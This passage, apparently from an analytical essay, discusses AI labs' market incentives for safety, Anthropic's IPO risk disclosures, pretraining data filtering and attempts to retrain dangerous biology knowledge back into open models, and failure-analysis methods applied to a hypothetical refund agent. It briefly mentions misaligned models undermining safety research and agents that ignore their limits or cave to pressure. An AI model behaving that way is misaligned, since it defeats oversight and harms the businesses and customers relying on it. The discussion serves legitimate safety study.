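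In passages quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic warns that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a similar warning about the company's own safety measures, one of which had already delayed the training of a new model. Anthropic also tells investors that "any safety-related controversy or incident" could significantly damage its business, so they have reason to worry about too little caution as well as too much.

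Anthropic, as quoted by Lansing, also says regulators have used its disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than "less transparent competitors." This gives a lab a reason not to publish the failures it finds, and perhaps to look less hard for them. A rival that runs fewer tests has fewer bad results to disclose, and outsiders may take the lack of reported failures as a sign of safety.

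Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. But the company also warns that its models increasingly perform its safety research and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Automating research to stay competitive could therefore make Anthropic's failure analysis less trustworthy.

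Risk warnings in a share offering need careful reading because companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warnings here don't come with probabilities. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages covered threats to the business, according to Nolan, and Anthropic admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete," in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The shares still opened 34% above their offer price of $83, EconoTimes reported. Investors evidently thought the business worth buying, but it is unclear from the price how much they cared about the risks, or whether they would have paid more for a faster Anthropic or a safer one.

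### Which failures cost sales

Business customers have good reason to pay for reliability. A shop whose refund agent loses orders has to hire people to find them, and it can switch suppliers when its contract ends. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. Lansing views the same incentive more cynically, arguing that Anthropic's openness about danger is good publicity because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

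There is little evidence that buyers act on this. Some of the IBM developers ranked a risk higher because clients worried about it, which shows that customers can influence what a team works on, but not how many sales depended on the result. Anthropic, the top-graded company in the Future of Life Institute's index, had $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months. Its reputation for caution hasn't kept customers away, though they may have bought its models mainly for their quality.

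Model quality seems to affect revenue quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, although it may also have been seasonal. If customers switch within months when a rival's model works better, a lab has strong reasons both to fix the failures customers notice and to release its next model soon.

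The clearest case of a buyer reacting to a lab's restrictions is the US government's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, and excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic now warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protections. The dispute shows that a lab can lose sales when a safeguard blocks something a customer wants to do. Because it was about permitted uses, it is weak evidence of whether customers value testing for faults.

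Market pressure on a supplier also depends on who a failure hurts. Suppose a company rents refund agents to 100 shops for $50,000 a year each. If a fault leaves 5% of requests unanswered, shoppers complain within days, and if ten shops cancel, the supplier loses $500,000 a year. If a fault causes the agents to pay refunds to impostors, the shops are also hurt, but they may renew their contracts before an audit uncovers the fault.

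Now suppose the agent occasionally gives a customer's home address to a stranger. That customer has no contract with the supplier to cancel and may never learn where the stranger got the address. The shop will push for a fix if it hears about the leak and fears losing business or being sued. Otherwise, the supplier can keep all 100 contracts.

Market incentives are least adequate for preventing the largest harms. For example, a company worth $100 billion might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. Preventing that accident would be worth about $1 billion a year to everyone affected. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so on financial grounds alone it would spend no more than about $100 million a year on prevention. Insurance could close some of the gap if insurers charged for the full risk and demanded precautions. But according to Nolan, Anthropic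 tells investors that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

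## What gets decided at the earliest design stage

Before a team builds a product, it can forecast what the product will earn but has no failures to examine. It still has to decide whether to build the product, what quantity to optimise, what data to train on and how much the system may do without approval. Those choices determine which failures are possible later. If the team has only a success metric at this stage, it will probably make all four choices with that metric in mind.

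### Whether to build it

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month and an agent would save $3.50 on each. A team guided by that forecast will favour an agent that decides every refund, because that version handles the most requests. To anticipate failures, the team would start by asking which refunds an agent could get right and what happens when it gets one wrong.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 85% of these cases, the system had already been deployed. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or loss of privacy contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, while a shortage of resources contributed to only four.

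They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and five they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Here the reasons were very different. Problems during development, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14 of the 17 cases, and ethical concerns in three. Teams abandoned six of the 12 systems while still defining the problem or collecting data.

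Neither source shows how often companies stop early. The database relies on public reports, so it misses ideas that teams quietly dropped, and the survey is small. Most of the practitioners surveyed reported no set process for deciding whether to build. Two teams had trouble establishing the correct answers for their data, yet gave up only after training a model. Another practitioner warned a client that a system would invent content, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

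Earlier interviews suggest the same. For *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality* (2022), Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues interviewed one person at each of 12 Finnish companies that develop AI. Eight of the companies had no established process for designing AI applications, and 11 left users out of early testing. The companies judged early results by the expectations and metrics of the client, who was often not the user. In such a company, someone argues for the completion rate from the first meeting, but perhaps nobody raises the risk that the agent will reject a customer's valid claim. However, eight interviewees said they used AI only when it was the best solution.

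If a team drops an idea at this stage, it loses the time spent in a few meetings. If the shop drops its agent a year after launch, it loses what it spent on development and may have to rehire the staff who used to handle refunds. It may also be tempted to bring the agent back. Chappidi and Singh excluded many incidents from their count because the organisation had only paused the system, changed a feature or moved it elsewhere.

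### Comparing likely performance with required performance

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for teams to make before writing any code. The team estimates how well a model can realistically perform, given the available data, and how well it must perform to be useful without causing harm. If the required level is higher than the realistic one, the team should change the idea or drop it. Performance here means how well the system meets the human need behind the task, which accuracy on a test may not capture.

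The method is based on 774 cases, made up of 261 kinds of harmful incident, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. It consists of seven three-by-three grids. The three main grids compare expected performance with required performance, expected performance with the severity of errors, and expected gaps between groups of people with the importance of avoiding them. The other four help the team make those estimates and cover the quality of the data, what the model can't observe, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily someone could find and correct those errors.

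Two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show why the required level of accuracy matters. One scores reports of child maltreatment to help hotline staff decide which to investigate. The other, Hello Baby, uses similar records to find families with newborns who might want support, which they are free to decline. A mistake by the hotline system could separate a family or leave a child in danger, while a mistake by Hello Baby usually means an unnecessary offer of help. Mediocre predictions may therefore be good enough for Hello Baby but not for the hotline.

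The refund team can put rough numbers on its own required performance. If the agent saves s dollars per request and a wrongful payment costs the full refund of v dollars, the agent breaks even when its rate of wrongful payments, p, satisfies

p × v = s, so p = s / v

The table uses a saving of $3.50 and assumes that the staff the agent replaces almost never make a wrongful payment. The last column gives the number of tests the agent would have to complete without a wrongful payment for the team to be 95% confident that the agent will stay below the break-even rate.

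| Size of refund | Break-even rate of wrongful payments | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 17.5% | 16 |
| $60 | 5.8% | 50 |
| $600 | 0.58% | about 510 |
| $2,000 | 0.18% | about 1,700 |

The team then has to estimate what the agent can achieve. The agent can check order and delivery records, but it can't tell whether a box arrived empty or who is typing. Those gaps hardly matter for a $20 T-shirt, but a $2,000 laptop would require the agent to make no more than about one wrong payment in 570 requests. The team has little reason to expect that accuracy when some customers are trying to cheat. A better proposal would let the agent decide small refunds for items the warehouse has already received and have it prepare the other cases for a person.

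These figures leave out the cost to customers whose valid claims the agent rejects. They also change if staff make mistakes, because the system should be judged, according to Saxena and colleagues, by whether it adds to the existing risk. If staff wrongly pay 1% of claims, the agent can wrongly pay 1 percentage point more than the table allows and still break even.

The method has weaknesses. Saxena and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse from their cases, although impostors are one of the main dangers for a refund agent. They also demonstrated the grids on systems whose outcomes they already knew, so we don't yet know whether teams that use them make better choices. And estimates of what a model can do go out of date quickly. In one of their examples, a bot in 2023 muddled the order of the *Star Wars* films, which they explained by saying that language models lack the necessary grasp of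 time. A team today would be wrong to rule out an idea for that reason, and should repeat the comparison whenever a much better model appears.

### What quantity to optimise

Once a team has decided to build, it needs a target, and the easiest target is usually something already recorded. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict health care costs. The two are related because sick people generally cost more to treat.

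Health spending and medical need are not related in the same way for everyone. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Among patients it rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

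The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so more testing against the same target would not have exposed the problem. A team analyzing possible failures would have asked which patients might be very ill and still have low costs. Someone who knew how unequal access to care was could have answered that question before anyone trained a model.

The check can require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later test of three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. That sample was enough to identify the least biased target, though the researchers already knew what to look for because the earlier study had revealed the bias.

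The late repair was also fairly simple. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports that the original algorithm missed nearly 50,000 chronic conditions in Black patients, while a new version trained to predict health instead of spending missed about 8,000. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

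Changing the algorithm's target took little effort compared with the harm of leaving it unchanged. Correcting the algorithm later can only help future patients, because earlier patients have already missed care.

The refund team could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it wants the agent to recognise dishonest claims, but the shop's records show only which claims staff refused. If staff gave in to customers who kept complaining, the records will show persistent cheats as honest and some quiet, honest customers as cheats. An agent trained on these labels could predict refusals very accurately and still misjudge both groups. The team could check the labels against a thorough investigation of 200 old claims. A frontier lab faces a similar choice when it trains a model on user approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

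### What data to train on

A frontier lab that judges its data by benchmark scores has a reason to keep any text that might raise them. A team analyzing possible failures would ask what dangerous information the model could learn from the text, and whether the model's intended uses require it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can train away safeguards that the lab added at the end of development.

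In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a lab could keep knowledge of biological threats out of a model from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search, which took little computing power, flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier decided which of those to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. A stricter version removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.

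Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics but left their scores on unrelated tests about the same as the others'. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless text also quickly undid the later safeguards, but not the effects of filtering. A company adapting an open model could therefore remove a late safeguard by accident.

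The whole attack took less than a day on two chips, so those 10,000 steps are not a large obstacle in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker would have more trouble getting high-quality text on dangerous subjects than getting enough computing power. Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a web search might. A different kind of safeguard, added after training, helped with that problem, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with information supplied in the prompt.

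Other researchers disagree about how durable the protection is. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-tested the same models and concluded that the apparent advantage depended on the test setup and might be small or absent. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that the advantage could be larger. They trained a model on filtered text while actively suppressing medical knowledge, which they used as a harmless substitute. Restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much further training text as it did after filtering alone. The evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model is stronger than the evidence that it keeps a determined attacker from putting the knowledge back.

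Filtering may also work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. They say that most frontier labs already do some basic filtering, though those labs' models are far larger than the ones in these experiments. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering in biological models too, giving the example of Evo 2, whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training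 data.

Filtering suits specific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does much less to prevent general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A lab can leave out texts about dangerous viruses, but there is no comparable set it could remove to stop an agent from trying too hard to please an angry customer.

If a lab decides to filter its training data only after it has trained a model, it has to train the model again, which takes about 120 times as much compute as filtering at the start would have. A lab that regularly trains new models would probably filter the data for the next one instead, but if it had released the first model's weights, it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

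A product team usually has an easier time. If the refund agent learns from past conversations in which staff skipped the identity check for regular customers, it may learn to skip the check too. The team can remove those conversations and retrain the agent, perhaps within a day. But the conversations are hard to notice, because a skipped check followed by a quick refund looks like an excellent result in the records.

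### How much the system may do without approval

A team trying to raise the share of requests that its agent completes alone will give the agent as much freedom as possible. To analyze failure, the team would ask what the worst outcome is that the agent's permissions allow, whatever the cause. This question is useful early on because the team can answer it without predicting any particular failure mode.

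If the agent can issue refunds of any size, one mistake could cost the shop thousands of dollars. A limit of $50 per refund caps the loss from each mistake, but someone who found a weakness could still collect $50 a thousand times. Adding a limit of $2,000 a day on the agent's total refunds caps the loss at $14,000 even if nobody notices for a week. These limits work equally well against an impostor, a software bug and a problem nobody thought of. The payment system should enforce both limits, since an agent that misreads or ignores its instructions may also ignore a limit written in them.

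Saxena and colleagues compare two fraud detection products from Thomson Reuters. CLEAR can hold suspicious financial transactions until a person reviews them. Fraud Detect, which public agencies use to check benefit applications, automatically denied or suspended claims it flagged as fraudulent. They report that it left about 600,000 people in California without essential services. CLEAR also had better data and an easier task, so human review explains only part of the difference.

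Their comparison of two writing tools is closer to the refund agent because both tools relied on general language models. The owner of the technology site Gizmodo let a bot publish entertainment articles without human oversight, and many contained factual errors. At Duolingo, the language-learning company, teaching experts might pick three good sentences from ten that a model wrote, then turn them into exercises. The experts could use a model that was wrong much of the time, because its mistakes didn't reach learners.

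Review also has drawbacks. If 30% of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests exceed $50 and each takes two minutes to approve, staff will spend 100 hours a month on them. Reviewing every request would take more than 330 hours, and reviewers who almost always click "approve" may stop looking closely. Saxena and colleagues mention a similar problem with a hospital system for predicting sepsis, which raised so many false alarms that staff grew tired of them. The IBM developers who restricted their agents also found that tighter limits made the agents less useful.

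Loosening an agent's permissions later is usually easy, but tightening them is hard. If the shop starts by having a person approve every refund, it builds a record of how often that person disagrees with the agent. After 300 approvals in a row without a wrongful payment, the shop can be fairly confident that the rate of wrongful payments for similar requests is below 1%, and it can raise the limit for them. If it starts with no approvals, the software change to add them may take only minutes, but by then the shop may have moved its refund staff to other work, and customers will expect their money at once.

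### What late fixes cost

People who recommend early failure analysis often support it with two general claims. The first is that teams make most of the decisions that affect safety at the concept stage. Hartikainen and colleagues say something similar about users' needs and give it as their reason for studying early development, but they provide no count to support it. A count would be hard to interpret. A team might make four important decisions in its first month and thousands of small ones over the next two years, and one of the small ones could expose every customer's address. The cases above support a narrower claim, that a few early decisions can make whole groups of failures possible or impossible.

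The second claim is that a mistake costs many times more to fix late in a project than early, often 100 times more. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this idea to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works. Boehm used data from large software systems built at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when programmers often worked with punch cards and changing a program was slow.

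Later authors repeated the figures more often than they checked them. One report from 2004 listed nine sources as studies of what errors cost, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used real data from multiple projects. Several of the others used fictitious examples. Menzies and colleagues did find some later evidence that late fixes cost more. At one workshop, for example, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixing a defect after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early in large projects, but they didn't publish the underlying data.

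Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged when each defect entered the product, when it was removed and how long the fix took. They found that defects that had stayed in longer took neither consistently nor substantially more effort to fix.

This is good evidence against a universal rule, but it has limits. The typical team had six or seven people, and Boehm's own curve was flatter for small projects. All the teams used the same development method, which includes frequent reviews and was promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. The study counted only repairs made before delivery, so it doesn't measure what a fault costs once customers are using the product.

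Early decisions may even explain why some late fixes take little effort. Menzies and colleagues describe a missile defence system with a million lines of code in which design changes took only about twice the effort of other changes. Boehm credited this to the developers' early work on the main risks in the system's structure. In the same way, the refund team can change its agent's spending limit in minutes if it built the payment system to enforce one.

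For software that a team can update every day, the work of making a repair is often a small part of the total cost. A rough formula is

total cost = r + d × (t₁ + t₂)

where r is the cost of the repair itself, d is the damage per day, t₁ is the number of days before anyone notices the fault and t₂ is the number of days from then until the repair reaches users. Suppose a gap in the identity check loses the shop $200 a day, takes 90 days to notice and costs $500 to repair. With monthly updates and a 30-day wait, the total is $24,500. With daily updates, it falls to $18,700. That is still 37 times what the same repair would have cost before launch, although the engineers do exactly the same work.

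Daily updates shorten the wait for a fix only once someone has found the fault. If the shop audited its payments and noticed the gap after 10 days, the total would be $2,700. A fault that does little damage, such as a clumsy greeting, can wait until after launch because it costs about the same to fix then.

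## Methods for anticipating failure, and the case for learning from use

Engineers in older industries have developed structured ways to anticipate failures, and AI researchers have begun to borrow them. The refund team could use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to score the ways each part of its system could go wrong. It could also use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to trace how people and software control one another, or hold a premortem, in which everyone imagines that the agent has already failed and explains why. There is little evidence that any of these methods reduces incidents in AI products, and some people argue that teams learn more from careful use than from prediction.

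### Scoring failures one at a time

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes FMEA, in which the team first lists what the system has to do. The refund agent has to identify the customer, find the order, apply the refund rules and issue the payment. For each job, the team writes down how the agent could get it wrong, what would result and what might cause it. For example, the agent might pay an impostor because it accepts an order number as proof of identity, even though anyone who has seen the parcel's label knows that number.

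The team then gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect. A detection score of 10 means the shop's existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team works on the highest numbers first, and repeats the exercise as the design changes. Part of its worksheet might look like this.

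| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays someone posing as the customer | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Rejects a valid claim | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 |
| Exposes every customer's bank details | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Sends the confirmation in the wrong language | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Issues the same refund twice | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |

The method is flawed because it gives both failures a score of 60, so the team would treat them as equally urgent, even though exposing everyone's bank details could close the shop and a confirmation in the wrong language is a nuisance. Suppose the leak's occurrence score of 2 means it happens once in 100,000 conversations, and its detection score of 3 means the shop's checks miss it 30% of the time. Suppose the wrong-language message's scores of 4 and 5 mean it happens once in 1,000 conversations and is missed 50% of the time. If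 the leak would cost $1 million and each wrong-language message $5, the expected loss over 100,000 conversations is $300,000 from the leak and $250 from the messages.

The error comes from multiplying ranks as if they were quantities. A severity of 10 is far more than three times as bad as a severity of 3, but the formula treats it as only about 3.3 times as bad. Twenty-four combinations of scores produce 60, with severities from 1 to 10. A simple remedy is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. German and American carmakers adopted a similar approach in 2019, when their joint handbook replaced the product with a table that gives most weight to severity.

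The remedy doesn't help with the occurrence scores, which are mostly guesses for rare failures because checking them would take tens of thousands of test conversations. If one engineer scores the leak's occurrence at 2 and another scores it at 6, its product is 60 by the first score and 180 by the second. The worksheet can still be useful when the scores are poor, because while arguing over them one engineer may mention something the other doesn't know.

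### Tracing commands and feedback

A team using STPA starts from the losses it wants to avoid. For the shop, these might be paying the wrong person, refusing money it owes and disclosing personal information. The team then draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. In the shop's diagram, the manager sets the agent's rules and can switch it off, and the agent sends payment commands to the payment system. Payment confirmations, complaints and audit reports flow the other way.

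Next, the team considers how each command could cause a loss if it is not given, given wrongly or given at the wrong time. This table covers one of the agent's commands and one of the manager's.

| Problem | The agent orders a refund | The manager switches the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| No command | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing | The agent goes on paying impostors |
| Wrong command | An impostor gets the money | Customers lose a service that was working |
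| Wrong time | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked the return | Losses mount for a month before the manager acts |

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. Suppose the payment system sometimes takes 40 seconds to confirm a refund, and the agent waits 30 seconds before trying again. The customer gets paid twice, but engineers who examined either system alone might find nothing wrong, because the payment system worked and the agent followed its instructions. The manager's delay could arise because the finance department discovers the impostors in a monthly audit, records the money as fraud losses and never tells the team that runs the agent.

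Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers often neglect this kind of failure. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates one category from another. Kroll and colleagues point out that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. Boeing, for example, defended a new subsystem on its 737 MAX by citing the subsystem's record in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. Similarly, a refund agent may be unsafe even if the model it is built on has passed a lab's safety tests.

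*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) notes that STPA doesn't involve estimating how likely a failure is. That is an advantage for new products, which have no failure record to estimate from. But the team may finish with 40 possible failures and no guidance on which to address first. It could rank them using the severity scores from FMEA.

### What practitioners thought of the two methods

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people, across six companies, whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes explaining each method and about ten discussing it with the participant. The researchers concluded that both methods could bring structure to work that was often improvised, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

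These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering. Only two of the 30 were engineers, although engineers would have to fill in much of the worksheet. Nobody in the study used either method on a product and reported the results. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study of eight interviews, in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems.

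*Beyond the ML Model*, a follow-up from the same research group, applies both methods to the development of text-to-image systems. The researchers found possible harms in the models themselves and in the way models, users and development teams interacted. This shows that the methods can identify relevant concerns about AI, but not whether a product team would have missed those concerns without the methods or whether any of the harms would have happened.

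### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem takes much less preparation. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article, and Collins summarises the steps in *The premortem*. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons alone, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the lists run out. The manager uses the results to strengthen the plan.

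For the refund agent, the leader might ask the team to imagine that it is six months after launch and the shop has switched the agent off. An engineer might write that nobody was on call at weekends. Someone from customer service might recall that a few regulars always ask for a refund five times, and guess that the agent gave in on the fifth request. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software team said that the software's algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

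According to Collins, a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found only that people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, and the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Supporters often use this figure to say that a premortem improves foresight by 30%. Klein, for example, writes that imagining that an event has already happened improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

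A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues provides better evidence. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the scenario was based. The experiment is much more informative than a count of reasons because it compared the teams' risks with what happened in a real project, but it tested only one scenario, and the participants had no project of their own to defend.

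Other experiments measured confidence. Collins found that when 178 students assessed a plan for an influenza lockdown, a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reported a similar drop among 53 students assessing a university's response to a security breach. Lower confidence helps if a plan is weak, but neither result shows that the participants could tell a weak plan from a strong one.

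Premortems may also lead people to blame failure on things they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less overconfident, but blamed more of their imagined failures on outside causes such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team planning a product may behave differently. Even so, the refund team would be wise to go through its list afterwards and pick out the causes it can do something about. An engineer can do more about "we accepted an order number as proof of identity" than about "fraudsters got cleverer".

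### What the methods cost and whether they prevent incidents

The time these methods take depends on the system, so these figures for the refund agent are rough. A 90-minute premortem with six people takes nine hours of staff time. If four people spend 15 minutes on each of 40 failure modes, FMEA takes 40 hours. STPA might take 60 hours, with three people each spending a day drawing the diagram and another 12 hours working through the commands. The three engineers have 120 hours between them in the week before launch, so they could easily fit in the premortem, but FMEA would take a third of their time and STPA half.

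Fixing problems can take far longer than finding them. One person told Rismani and colleagues that some recommendations could "take months, maybe even years to fully fix". Another said product teams would call the work "nice" but point out that it didn't match how the company measured their performance.

No study described here compares incident rates between AI products whose teams used one of these methods and products whose teams didn't. Rismani and colleagues call for research on whether the methods work. They note that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, but those fields also have strict regulators and accident investigations, so the improvement can't be credited to a single method.

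A controlled trial of a method for anticipating failure would be hard to run. Suppose one product team in five has a serious incident each year, and the method would cut that to one in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 200 teams using the method and another 200 spending the same hours on ordinary testing. Incident counts might also be misleading, because a team that has learned to look for failures may record more of them.

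Kroll and colleagues doubt that a lack of foresight is the main problem. They review disasters such as the *Challenger* explosion and argue that people often knew about the dangers but did not act, because of deadlines, incentives or a dislike of bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened the bank's bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. The refund team could do the same on a small scale by lowering the occurrence score for impostors from 5 to 2, which would reduce the product from 210 to 84 without any change to the agent.

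For this reason, Kroll and colleagues think premortems and safety documents work only in organisations that already take bad news seriously. Elsewhere, they can become rituals that make people feel safe. Appointing an official critic doesn't solve this, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has limited influence when colleagues know the dissent is only procedural.

The argument is persuasive about how warnings get lost, but it rests on cases chosen because they ended badly. Engineers also warn about projects that turn out fine, and these accounts include no count of those warnings. If someone objects before every launch, an objection before the one that failed means little. Kroll and colleagues recognise a similar gap in their own field, where they say the benefits of documentation still need to be tested.

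### The case for learning from use

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against relying on foresight in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. Anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. When they can't, they spend money guarding against things that never happen and have less left to deal with what does. They also lose the benefits of whatever they prevented. His example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during a run but lowers it overall.

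The argument for learning from use is especially strong for AI agents. Customers can combine requests, languages, grievances and tricks in more ways than any team could list in a worksheet. Some failures also depend on how people respond to the product. For example, customers have to use an agent before they can learn that it gives in the fifth time they ask.

Prevention can also cost more than repair. Suppose the refund team lists N possible failures, of which n will actually happen, and can't tell which. Preventing or repairing each one costs c, and each failure that happens does damage D before the team repairs it. Waiting is cheaper than preventing everything when

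n(c + D) < Nc, or D < c(N/n − 1)

If the list has 40 possible failures, four of them will happen, and each costs $600 to fix, then waiting to fix only those four is cheaper as long as their average damage is below $5,400. Most of the refund agent's faults would do less damage than that. The team needs to be able to notice and repair failures anyway, because some won't be on its list.

Testing before release can also make a tool seem more reliable than it is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in Epic's internal tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. More testing of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem.

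OpenAI bases its release policy, which it calls iterative deployment, on similar reasoning. In a 2025 post on safety and alignment, it described progress toward very capable AI as a series of steps and argued that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It also argued that gradual release gives society time to adapt. OpenAI contrasted this approach with its caution over GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019.

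Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, starting with a small version, which Brundage considered an early case of iterative deployment. He worried more that the post tipped the company toward releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Both sides agree about releasing gradually but differ over what to do when evidence is missing. If an engineer suspects that the refund agent will pay impostors but can't produce a case, the shop can launch to find out or wait until it has checked. A shop that requires proof before delaying will launch whenever a risk is suspected but unproven, and it may get the proof only after customers have suffered losses.

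Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the idea of resilience to society as a whole. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on every model being well behaved. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it "must become central", but they still want a broad range of protections, including alignment. Their argument concerns institutions more than a product team's decision about when to launch. A bank that can stop a fraudulent transfer is protected whether or not an AI developer was careful, but developers are still responsible for taking care.

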